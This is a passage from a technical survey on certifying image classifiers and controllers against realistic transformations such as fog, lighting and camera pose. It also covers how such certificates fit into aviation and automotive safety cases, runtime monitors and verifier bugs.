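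That conclusion doesn't follow from the laps. The car left its lane in full-strength fog and full-strength low sun, where the criterion gives 0.69 and 0.37. A larger error at an intermediate strength cannot explain a failure at full strength. The same happened with the clear-trained network on the highway under a low sun. So in three of the five cases where the car left its lane, the condition it was driving in passes the criterion, and the certificate fails only because it covers a larger set of images.

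Averaging over a whole lap may be to blame. A steering error of ten times the tolerance at two of the 133 positions adds only 0.15 to the average. Yet by the study's formula, an error that large takes the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds, and the positions are 1.6 seconds apart. After the car has drifted, the camera is also in positions where the team recorded no frames. Judging each frame separately would not solve this, because the team found that it rejects networks that drive well. An average over a few seconds would fit the formula better.

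The arterial results may also be hard to repeat. The team trained sixteen mixed networks independently, and none passed a stricter driving test.

### Is a half-blend half-strength fog?

The standard fog formula gives a rough answer, even though it matches the simulator's fog imperfectly. A fraction t of an object's light reaches the camera, and the fog's glow fills in the rest:

pixel = t·(object) + (1 − t)·(glow), where t = e^(−β·distance)

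and β is the density of the fog. Halving the density changes t to √t. A half-blend of the clear and foggy pictures changes it to (1 + t)/2.

For a nearby object with t = 0.81, fog of half the density gives 0.90 and a half-blend gives 0.905. For a distant object with t = 0.04, they give 0.20 and 0.52. The half-blend therefore shows distant traffic with more than twice the contrast it would have in half-density fog, so it looks more like a foggy photograph laid over a clear one than like thinner fog.

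Changing the blend strength cannot fix this, because the near object needs s = 0.53 and the far one needs s = 0.83. If both objects have a pixel value of 0.1 and the glow is 0.8, the best compromise misses both by 0.034, or about 9 levels out of 255. The steering certificates cover only exact blends, so they do not allow for this error.

Blending a day image with a night image gives the wrong brightness because the camera's tone curve makes pixel values not proportional to light. If they were proportional, a half-blend would correctly show the scene with half the daylight and half the headlight beam, since light from separate sources adds up. With the tone curve, a pixel stored as 0.8 by day and 0.1 at night should become 0.59 when the two lights are mixed equally, but the blend gives 0.45. The sun also moves as it sets, so blending an image with a high sun and one with a low sun leaves two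 sets of faint shadows, which no time of day produces.

The strengths of 0.41 and 0.60 are mixing proportions, and it is unclear whether any real fog or evening light corresponds to them. Ghalan and colleagues leave driving at intermediate strengths to future work. Before those driving tests, someone could render thinner fog from the recorded positions and measure how far each image is from the nearest blend. If the distance is small and the network steers similarly on both images, the intermediate failures deserve attention.

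### All views of a scene model

Simulator frames come from fixed camera poses, so blending them doesn't cover camera movement. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Li and colleagues who wrote *TSS*, instead treat the camera's pose as the unknown. Their input is a Gaussian splat model, a scene made of many thousands of soft, coloured blobs. Software fits each blob's position, shape, colour and opacity to a set of photographs. To draw a new view, a renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends their colours, with near blobs covering far ones. The rendered views include parallax and background revealed as the camera moves, which homographies lack.

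The program, AbstractSplat, takes a range of camera poses and computes limits on the output of each step of the renderer, much as a verifier does for each layer of a network. It returns the lowest and highest value for each colour channel of each pixel. A theorem guarantees that every image the model can produce from a pose in the range lies within these limits. Unlike the smoothing methods for point clouds, AbstractSplat doesn't use sampling or voting.

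Depth order is one of the difficult steps because either of two blobs may be in front over a range of poses. A method that sorts the blobs can then count the same one several times. AbstractSplat instead checks, for each pair, whether one blob can hide the other. In an example with three blobs, sorting gave an upper limit of 0.653 for the red value of one pixel. The pairwise method gave 0.575, and random sampling found values up to 0.574.

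The limits are much looser over whole scenes. The table gives the gap between a pixel's brightest and darkest possible colours, which cannot exceed √3, or about 1.73. Distances are in each scene's own units, and angles are converted to degrees.

| Scene | Camera range | Time | Average gap, guaranteed | Average gap, sampled | Worst pixel, guaranteed | Worst pixel, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
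| Toy bulldozer | Position, 0.1 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Toy bulldozer | One angle, 5.7° | 22 min | 0.51 | 0.22 | 1.73 | 1.57 |
| Simulated airport | One angle, 0.06° | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.64 | 0.62 |
| Real garden | Sideways, 0.05 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.73 | 0.83 |
| Real tree stump | Position, 0.002 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.53 | 0.41 |

Sampling can miss extreme views, so the true gaps lie between the two columns. A gap of 1.73 means that the limits allow at least one pixel to take any colour. Splitting the range of poses into more pieces tightens the limits slowly. In a scene with pine trees, going from 100 pieces to 200 reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

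These limits are probably too wide to certify a classifier if each pixel's interval is treated separately. Even for the tree stump, an average gap of 0.12 means each colour can vary by about 0.035 either way, slightly more than 8/255, the larger radius used in certified training on CIFAR-10. The worst pixels vary much more. AbstractSplat also computes how each pixel's limits depend on the pose. Passing that dependence to a verifier would keep the pixels linked, as DeepG does for rotation. Li and colleagues have so far computed only sets of images, and they name verifying complete systems as a possible next step.

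The same program can vary the scene itself. In one test, the trees could move by a metre, and in others their colour or opacity could change. A certificate could cover moving objects this way if someone specifies which blobs move and how far.

Long, thin blobs cause problems in practice because a tiny change of view can greatly alter their computed outline. Retraining a scene with a penalty on such blobs gave much tighter limits. Anyone who does this should check the new model against photographs again, since the penalty is meant to help the proof rather than make the images more realistic.

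### From the render to the photograph

A splat model can render a convincing image that has the wrong colours or is missing a lamp post. In *QuantileGS*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that abstract rendering certifies how the rendered image varies, but not how far it is from the observed colours. Their method, published in November 2026, estimates that distance.

The method leaves the splat model unchanged but adds two numbers to each blob, the predicted median and 90th percentile of the error at the pixels it covers. The renderer blends these numbers as it blends colours, so each new view comes with a map of error limits. The method then compares the predictions with held-out photographs and adjusts the limits until they hold for about 90% of the pixels.

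The adjustment raised the share of new pixels for which the limits held from 69.6% to 89.6% on LLFF, a set of eight forward-facing scenes, and from 80.1% to 92.1% on the nine scenes of Mip-NeRF 360. The average limit on those nine scenes was 0.093, or 24 levels out of 255, which is three times the radius of 8/255. The error in a single colour may be larger, because the limit bounds the average error of the three colours.

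A guarantee that most pixels are within their limits is also of little use to a certificate that needs all of them to be. If 90% of the pixels in a 224-by-224 picture are within their limits, about 5,000 are not, and those could include the entire road sign. The errors may also cluster in certain views. *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Chu, Pan and Shi, 2026) tested this on 13 real scenes. With limits calibrated on pooled pixels, 89.9% of all pixels were within their limits, but only 61.4% of the views had at least 90% of their pixels within them.

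They address this by calibrating on whole views. For each held-out photograph, they find the smallest factor by which the predicted error limits must grow to cover 90% of its pixels. They sort the factors from m photographs in ascending order and use the one at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure rate. For 19 photographs and α = 0.1, that is the 18th smallest. With a target of 90% of views, the scaled limits covered at least 90% of the pixels in 91.7% to 92.0% of new views.

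The theorem of Chu and colleagues lets the user choose the share of pixels to cover. If that share is 100%, each factor depends on the worst pixel in the photograph, and the whole new photograph lies within the limits with probability at least 1 − α, as the containment premise requires. The limits would be much wider, however, because one missing lamp post could determine them. A low failure rate also needs many photographs, at least 9 for α = 0.1 and 999 for α = 0.001. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues held out 21 to 54 per scene, which would support a failure rate of about 2% to 5%.

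An engineer could combine the two methods by using AbstractSplat to enclose all rendered views and then widening the limits by the measured error. The combined guarantee would be statistical and would apply to a new view drawn from the same source as the calibration views, so it could fail more often for an unusual pose. It would also hold only under similar conditions, so photographs from one dry afternoon could not calibrate the error on a wet road, where reflections change what the camera records.

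### Sets learned from examples

A learned set can cover changes that nobody has a formula or scene model for, but its reliability depends on the examples and on how well a network has generalised from them.

Wong and Kolter measure how closely a learned set matches known image changes. They train a generator on pairs of pictures, including real photographs of the same scene under different lighting. Given one picture and a short list of internal settings, the generator produces an altered version. The certified set consists of its outputs for all settings within a fixed distance of the centre. They search this set for the closest match to an actual altered picture, and report an error of 0.006 for lighting and 0.11 for digits with a known rotation, shift and skew. If the lighting figure is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 0.08, or 20 levels out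 of 255. These results are some evidence that the set contains such changes, but the match is too loose for a proof that allows only a small error per pixel.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents GCERT, a system that represents a change such as "add rain" or "close the eyes" as a straight line through an image generator's internal settings. GCERT retrains the generator so that pictures change gradually along the line and unrelated features stay the same. A verifier then analyses the generator and the classifier as one network. Because the input is only a line segment, exact analysis takes far less computation than it would for a whole region.

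The proof is complete, but it applies to the images the generator produces. GCERT learns weather changes from unpaired sunny and rainy photographs, so its rainy version of a street can't be compared with a real photograph of that street in the rain. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that true references are hard to obtain for weather and facial changes, so they measured correctness on changes such as rotation and scaling. All of those checks succeeded, but they are weak evidence that the rainy images are correct. Yuan and colleagues also state that GCERT does not cover changes missing from the training data.

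### Changes defined by words or neighbours

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, need no example pictures of the change. They study CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, or vectors, of length 1. It labels a picture with the caption whose vector is most similar. Two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane. The method turns the part of the picture's vector that lies in this plane through an angle φ and leaves the rest unchanged. The margin between two labels is then

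A·cos φ + B·sin φ + C,

and solving for zero gives the exact angles at which the label can change. In one example, the label switches from gyoza to samosa 77% of the way towards "triangular".

For A = 0.10, B = −0.08 and C = −0.02, the margin reaches zero at 42 degrees. A real picture of the changed object may have a slightly different vector, so the paper allows an error of up to δ. The margin must exceed δ times the distance between the two label vectors. If δ = 0.05 and that distance is 0.6, the margin must exceed 0.03, and the certified range shrinks to 28 degrees.

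The paper leaves δ for the user to choose and does not estimate its real value. It defines δ as the maximum distance between matching pictures and captions. The margin can never exceed the distance between the label vectors, so no certificate is possible once δ reaches 1. A matching pair is at least 1 apart when its similarity score is 0.5 or lower, and scores near 0.3 are common for CLIP.

Yang and colleagues also compared their path with sequences of real pictures by measuring the share of each over which the label stays the same. For changes of viewpoint in aircraft pictures, the two shares differed by 26.8 percentage points on average, compared with 31.9 for an older method. For changes of car colour, they differed by 11.3 points, compared with 32.8. But the test is partly circular, because the team used the vision-language model itself to order the real pictures.

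Niazi and colleagues take the directions of change from the data. For each picture, they find its 500 nearest neighbours in a collection and measure how these vary. They apply randomized smoothing with more noise in the directions where the neighbours vary more, so the certified set is an ellipsoid stretched along the directions of greatest variation. At the highest noise setting in their main comparison, they certified 86% of 100 face photographs for smile detection. Ordinary smoothing scored 45%, because it had collapsed to always answering "no smile". They note that the same setting does not mean equally strong noise in the two methods. Part of the gain may therefore come from milder changes.

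The ellipsoid is smaller than its description suggests. With 100 random copies per picture and the paper's confidence level, its radius is at most 1.5 standard deviations of the neighbours' variation at that setting. But 500 neighbours vary in about 499 directions, so they lie roughly √499 ≈ 22 standard deviations from their centre and about 32 from each other, and the ellipsoid can contain at most one of them. This calculation ignores a small correction that the method applies to the directions with the least variation. The certificate covers small steps in the directions in which real faces differ, but these steps don't reach another real face.

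The set also includes no change outside those directions. Sensor noise alters every pixel independently, so a second photograph of the same face would almost certainly fall outside the set. The proof also keeps the original picture's noise pattern fixed, but a system that looked up the second photograph's neighbours would use a different pattern, which the guarantee does not cover. Niazi and colleagues expect the method to suit aligned faces and learned features better than ordinary photographs, where shifting an object slightly can change which pictures count as neighbours.

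### Comparing the approaches

| Source of the set | Realism | Strength of proof | Cost | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended simulator frames | As good as the simulator at the endpoints, doubtful in between | Deterministic, for steering averaged over a lap | Minutes per road and condition, for small networks | The simulator, the blends and the steering criterion |
| Views of a splat model | Includes parallax and hidden background | Deterministic, for pixel limits only | Minutes to hours per viewpoint, for small images | The scene model |
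| Splat views with measured error | Checked against photographs of the scene | Statistical, for a random new view | Extra photographs of every scene | Conditions match those of the calibration photographs |
| Generator trained on photograph pairs | Real lighting, with a measurable error | Statistical, for a vote | Many paired photographs | The error stays as low in new scenes |
| Line through a generator's settings | Natural-looking, but unmeasured for weather | Deterministic and exact, for generated pictures | A trained generator that covers the change | The generator's idea of the change |
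| Path between captions | Unknown, since the path contains no pictures | Exact along the path | Very low, with no extra data | Words and pictures change in the same direction |
| Noise shaped by neighbours | Real directions of change, but small steps | Statistical, for a vote with fixed noise | A neighbour search and over 100 network runs per picture | Neighbours differ in the ways that matter |

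## What can such a certificate support in a safety case?

Anyone who wants to use a verified network in an aircraft or car has to persuade others, usually a regulator, that the whole system is safe enough. The certificate is one piece of evidence for this, and its value depends on the rest of the safety argument.

### Two meanings of "certified"

In the research described so far, "certified" means a proof succeeded for one image and one range. In aviation, it means an authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has approved a product for its intended use. A network can have proofs for 98% of its test images without being approved, and an authority may approve a system that contains no such proof.

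A NASA memorandum by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, lists what an authority might want to see before it approves a learned component. The list includes robustness to disturbed and unexpected inputs, and the use of formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and proving properties). It also includes requirements, representative data, measured performance and tests of the installed software. The memorandum does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk.

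### A sample argument for a runway camera

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. GE Aerospace led the work and the FAA sponsored it, but it is not FAA policy. Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose. A flight management system combines the three estimates and steers through the autopilot.

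The team rates incorrect steering as catastrophic and traces it to misleading position data, and then to two failures of the network. The first is a wrong estimate on images with noise, tilt or stretching that the training data lacked. The second is an input unlike the training data, for example after a sensor update. Transformation certificates mainly address the first failure.

The table sets out an argument for one camera of such a system. The numbers are illustrative except for the 10-metre limit, which comes from a published simulation of the same runway.

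| Step | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard | A misleading estimate can steer the aircraft off the runway | Assumed, from an expert hazard assessment |
| 2. Tolerance | Errors of up to 2 m and 3° keep the aircraft within 10 m of the centre line | Proved for a simple steering model, assumed for the aircraft |
| 3. Operating condition | The light stays between 0.8 and 1.2 times its level in the test image, and the camera tilts by at most 0.8° | Assumed, unless sensors check it during each landing |
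| 4. Parameter range | Contrast factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and rotations within 0.8° cover that condition | Measured, from the camera's tone curve and mounting |
| 5. Containment | Every real image under that condition lies within the slack e of the family | Measured for sample scenes, assumed for the rest |
| 6. Accuracy | On the unaltered test images, the estimates are within 1 m and 1.5° of the truth | Measured |
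| 7. Certificate | Over the whole range and slack, the estimates move by at most 1 m and 1.5° | Proved, if the software is sound |
| 8. New scenes | Steps 5 to 7 also hold for nearly all images in future landings | Measured on a sample, with statistical confidence |
| 9. System | The aircraft stays on the runway under the stated condition | Follows only if the other steps hold |

The certificate supplies step 7, and its limits plus the errors in step 6 make up the total allowed in step 2. Step 7 needs a number to prove, but the example requirements of Paul and colleagues have the system compute the angle to the centre line without setting a tolerance. They also require training images that cover all known variations. That is a requirement on the data rather than on the trained network's behaviour, and a certificate could show whether the training worked.

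The proof also has to start from the full-size picture, before any preprocessing. In the public model that Paul and colleagues adopt, software crops the picture and divides it into 128 boxes. It averages the 16 brightest pixels in each box, then shifts all the values so that their mean is 0.5. If the light adds the same offset to every pixel and no pixels clip, each box average rises by that offset, the final shift removes it, and the network's input does not change. A brightness certificate computed at the network's input would therefore cover pictures that the network never receives. A contrast change does survive the shift. To cover a tilted camera, the verifier has to rotate the full-size picture and follow it through the selection of the brightest pixels.

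Step 8 is far too weak for a catastrophic hazard. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect such failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If engineers checked 3,000 independently chosen landings and found no failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000 landings. Three cameras would all fail together once in a billion landings if they failed independently at that rate, but if they run the same network, a low sun ahead can cause the same error in all three. In the example cross-check, the flight management system reports a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles, so a shared error would not trigger an alarm.

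Paul and colleagues expect the operating conditions of most such components to be "unbounded", so a network may always meet an acceptable image that it gets wrong. They therefore let other parts of the aircraft limit the effects of failures that requirements on the network cannot prevent. Their argument has three parts. Intent means that the requirements capture what people want, correctness means that the product meets those requirements, and innocuity means that anything in the product that they don't require does no unacceptable harm. A robustness proof can support correctness but contributes little to intent or innocuity.

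### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) gives guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them under human oversight. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues explain in *MLEAP*, the summary of an EASA research project that ended in May 2024, that the concept paper distinguishes stability, which concerns ordinary inputs, from robustness, which concerns adverse inputs such as edge cases, outliers and attacks. ISO and IEC standards mostly call both properties robustness. In EASA's terms, a proof for small camera tilts within the ODD would count towards stability, while a proof at the edge of the ODD would count towards robustness. An applicant should state which property a certificate is meant to support.

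EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the concept paper's objectives. The study tested these methods on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last, for maintenance on the ground. This is a much easier case than a network that processes camera images. For larger problems, the "scalability and applicability" of the tools "need further development", according to the project's summary.

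EASA set up the MLEAP project to find concrete ways of meeting the concept paper's objectives, including guarantees on robustness. The project's image task was to find damage on parked aircraft. Galibert and colleagues rate formal methods as suitable for stability and reachability (which states a system can get into), but poorly suited to measuring bias or variance. They rate scalability as "doable but locally", so proofs usually cover the surroundings of chosen inputs instead of the whole input space. They recommend combining proofs with statistical tests and expert judgement. EASA does not necessarily share the team's views.

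No aviation standard for learned components settles this question yet. A joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing one, ED-324/ARP6983. In the 2026 conference talk *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov described it as "currently being developed" and predicted a large role for formal methods. Paul and colleagues propose that, until it appears, existing standards cover the conventional hardware and software, as 2024 FAA guidance recommends where possible, and arguments like those above cover the network.

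For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera misreading a sign in glare, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Engineers can use a standard for the proof method to show that they did the proof properly, but they still have to show that the parameter range fits their vehicle.

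### Errors that persist and errors that cancel

Step 2 of the sample argument turns errors in single frames into a limit on where the aircraft goes. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the equations for a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on the simulated runway. Let p be its distance from the centre line in metres and θ its heading error, here taken in degrees. The steering angle is

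φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Now suppose the network always overestimates p by e and θ by h. The aircraft can hold a steady course only when its heading error and its steering angle are both zero. Setting −0.74(p + e) − 0.44h = 0 gives

p = −(e + 0.59h).

With errors of 2 metres and 3 degrees, the aircraft settles 3.8 metres from the centre line, where the controller's estimated correction is zero.

Errors that change at random from frame to frame partly cancel out. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* describes a version of this benchmark in which the controller updates its steering once a second. If the position error takes a fresh random value at each update, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the aircraft strays from its course with a standard deviation of only about 0.28 metres. A constant error of 1 metre displaces the aircraft by 1 metre.

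For small angles, a constant error at the limit pushes the aircraft about as far as any pattern of errors within the limits can. So if the aircraft starts 5 metres off centre with its nose straight, it stays within 5 + 3.8 = 8.8 metres, and step 2 holds for this model.

The changes that certificates cover tend to cause persistent errors. A tilted bracket or a dim evening lasts for the whole landing, so any error it causes will probably be in the same direction from frame to frame. An average over many frames still shows this kind of error, but it can hide a short, large one, as in the CARLA steering study.

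The frame limits also don't show whether the steering law works. At 30 metres per second, with one update a second, the same law overcorrects so strongly that even perfect estimates would not keep the aircraft on the runway. A safety argument for the period just after touchdown therefore needs its own equations, and probably faster updates.

*Adaptive stress testing* instead searches for a sequence of disturbances that together cause an accident. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) found sequences of image changes that led a taxiing aircraft off the taxiway. The paper stresses that robustness around single images "does not address closed-loop safety", where each output moves the vehicle and so changes the next image.

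### Proofs for the whole loop

A closed-loop proof requires knowing which images the camera could record from each position. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) puts a geometric model of the camera in front of a landing controller, which turns the question about the whole landing into several robustness questions that existing verifiers can handle.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, allow different objects in the picture to move differently. One of their test tasks is a swinging arm with two links. Suppose the first joint's angle lies between 45 and 50 degrees and the second's between 10 and 13. The program treats each link as a separate cut-out. It rotates the first link by its angle, and it rotates the second and moves it along with the end of the first. DeepG, the tool that computes straight-line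 limits for rotated pixels, supplies limits for each cut-out. The program then

- combines them into limits on the whole picture,
- passes these through the controller to get a range of commands,
- and passes the commands through the equations of motion to get a range of next positions.

That range becomes the starting point for the next step, so the parameter range of a transformation certificate comes from the physical state of the machine and nobody has to pick it by hand. For pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, computing the picture limits took 4 to 26 seconds, depending on the task.

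The limits loosen with each step, because each step starts from a range that is already slightly too wide. The method also needs the equations of motion and a scene that divides neatly into objects. In these tasks, software draws the pictures from a few simple shapes, so the containment premise is nearly true by construction. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a real camera would require further guarantees.

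*Stochastic World Models* goes further in time but relies on a learned camera model. The task is emergency braking in front of a stationary obstacle, from any distance up to 60 metres and any speed up to 30 metres per second. The verifier divides these starting conditions into 10,000 cells:

| Camera model | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier greyscale model | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
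| New colour model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

In most of the unsafe cells, the car starts too close to stop in time, even with perfect perception. With the benchmark's strongest braking, 7.93 metres per second squared, it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v, and about 32% of the starting conditions leave less distance than that. The proved cells are more informative, since they cover every image that the camera model can produce at every step. But the team trained and tested that model on simulated pictures, and states that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera.

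### Monitors for the assumptions

Some assumptions in the sample argument can be checked during operation, for example by measuring roll with an inertial sensor and brightness with a light meter. An alarm based on these readings has to allow for sensor error. If the certified roll is 10.8 degrees and the sensor is accurate to 0.5 degrees, the alarm should sound at 10.3 degrees.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a small runway detector. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation lie within the ODD. The second compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third checks for unusual values inside the network. The table below gives the results on 2,212 simulated pictures. Its last column can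 be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

(The first three columns of figures are shares of all images.)

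The three monitors together catch about half of the errors, but they reject 40.8% of all images to do so. The errors they catch make up 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would catch 8.2%. Among the images they accept, the detector is wrong almost as often as it is without the monitors. Dario and colleagues conclude that current monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

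Artificial damage to the pictures gave more extreme results. With mild sensor noise, the image-property monitor let no errors through, but only because it rejected 99.8% of all pictures. With medium "frosted" blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of all pictures, and the monitor missed most of these errors, amounting to 32.7% of all pictures.

Part of the difficulty is that networks often handle unfamiliar inputs well and can fail on familiar ones, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they detect. A monitor used with a certificate can also be judged by whether it detects inputs outside the certified range. Flagging a roll angle beyond that range is correct even if the network would have coped with it, because the proof no longer applies there.

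The containment premise is the hardest to monitor, since the system has no reference photograph of the scene ahead. Flat objects with a known shape are an exception. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) compute what a traffic sign or runway marking should look like from each camera position, in pure black and white. They then train a network to estimate the camera's position with a guaranteed error limit. The guarantee assumes that the object is fully visible, that clearly different positions give different pictures, and that the real picture differs from the computed one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. In operation, a system could redraw the marking from the estimated position and count the pixels that differ from the real picture. A large mismatch would show that something is wrong,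 but a small one would not prove that the estimate is right.

### Bugs, rounding and the installed network

Step 7 assumes that the verification software correctly implements its theorem. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) report finding three problems in a published program for pixel-ball certificates. The program calculates a limit on how fast the network's scores can change and compares that limit with the margin.

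The most striking problem arose in networks with very small weights. The team repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then computed limits that were far too small. It reported that 98.42% of 10,000 handwritten digits were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the digits it had certified, the team found changes within that radius that altered the label.

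Another bug led to certificates for any output whose scores were all equal, even though the smallest change can break such a tie. The third problem came from floating-point arithmetic, in which computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits. When the weights were tiny, rounding produced an incorrect limit of zero on how much the scores could change.

These failures show that a program can report near-perfect robustness for a network that has almost none. They need unusual weights or specially chosen inputs, so they do not show that published scores are generally wrong. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) makes the general point that the radius a program computes may be larger than the radius its theorem justifies.

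Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier whose code a computer has checked against a formal definition of robustness. It uses exact fractions to avoid rounding, but it handles only simple, fully connected networks and pixel balls, and some rounding problems remain outside the certifier. A transformation certifier would need similar checks for interpolation, clipping and the splitting of ranges. Until those exist, running two independently written verifiers and attacking every certified image is a sensible precaution, because any successful attack inside the certified range would expose a bug.

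The network on the aircraft may also differ from the one in the proof, because engineers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. In the three-pixel example, the smallest margin over the joint contrast and brightness range is 0.005. If a chip stores constants as multiples of 1/32, the 0.15 in the margin formula becomes 0.15625 and the smallest margin drops to −0.00125, which makes the certificate false. The classifier still labels the original image correctly, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. Paul and colleagues call for verifying both the trained model and its installed version. For a certificate, this means repeating the proof on the installed weights or accounting in the proof for the largest possible difference between the two versions.

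### Is a proof over a simplified set worth having?

Mangal and colleagues defend certificates even for pixel balls. They see robustness to changes that people cannot notice as a minimum requirement for critical uses. Since "same meaning" has no general definition, they consider simple sets like these the practical basis for proofs. Unlike a test, which covers only known attacks, a proof also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

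Critics say a pixel ball is too weak a model of an attacker because attackers can make changes outside it, and too strong because it assumes they control every pixel. Readers of a safety case may mistake a proof about this unrealistic set of images for a proof about the real world.

Transformation certificates may be more open to that misreading than pixel balls. Few people would take a pixel radius of 8/255 to describe a real-world condition, but "brightness within 0.4" sounds like a statement about daylight. The objection applies to the safety argument rather than the proof. A safety case gives false assurance if it moves straight from "certified to 10 degrees" to "safe when the aircraft rolls by 10 degrees". It can avoid this by stating the containment premise separately and supporting it with measurements.

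The minimum-requirement argument is strongest where someone might tamper with the images. Without an attacker, a camera is unlikely to produce the exact pattern of pixel changes that fools a network, so a failed ball certificate is weak evidence of danger. Balls are a poor model of fog or parallax, but they can be a useful part of a larger certificate. A small ball is a suitable shape for sensor noise and small modelling errors, so it can give the containment premise a margin for them.

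Mangal and colleagues also argue that a classifier can be both accurate and provably robust if images with different labels lie far enough apart. Their result is that such classifiers exist, but current training does not produce them. For example, an ImageNet classifier smoothed for rotation loses much of its accuracy on upright images. A safety case that accepts such a loss to gain a proof has to show that the trade makes accidents less likely.

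### Narrower uses

Certificates are easier to justify when they fill the gaps between tests. Suppose engineers photograph a runway with the camera rolled to every whole degree from −10 to 10. These 21 photographs show whether the camera, the formula and the network behave as expected at those angles. If they do, a certificate can cover the angles in between. The formula for roll is nearly exact, and the engineers can measure the residual directly from the photographs. This use requires a much weaker containment premise than a claim about all weather does.

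Verifiers can also find failures, as they did for the wildfire detector. If a verifier finds that the network gives a wrong label at a roll of 7.3 degrees, an engineer can turn the real camera to that angle and take a picture. If the network also fails on that picture, the team has found a real fault without having to prove containment. When the verifier can't decide a case, the engineers have no specific failure to test with the camera.

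Comparing networks needs more care, because a certified score depends on both the network and the tool. Mangal and colleagues note that certified training can make even fast, imprecise tools work well, so a higher score may only mean that a network suits the verifier. Attacks help separate the two effects, because the certified share is a lower limit on the share of images on which a network is robust, and the share that survives attack is an upper limit. If network A has certificates for 70% of the images and only 60% survive an attack on network B, then A is more robust on those images and that range, whichever tool produced the proof. If 80% survive the attack on B, these figures don't show which network is more robust.
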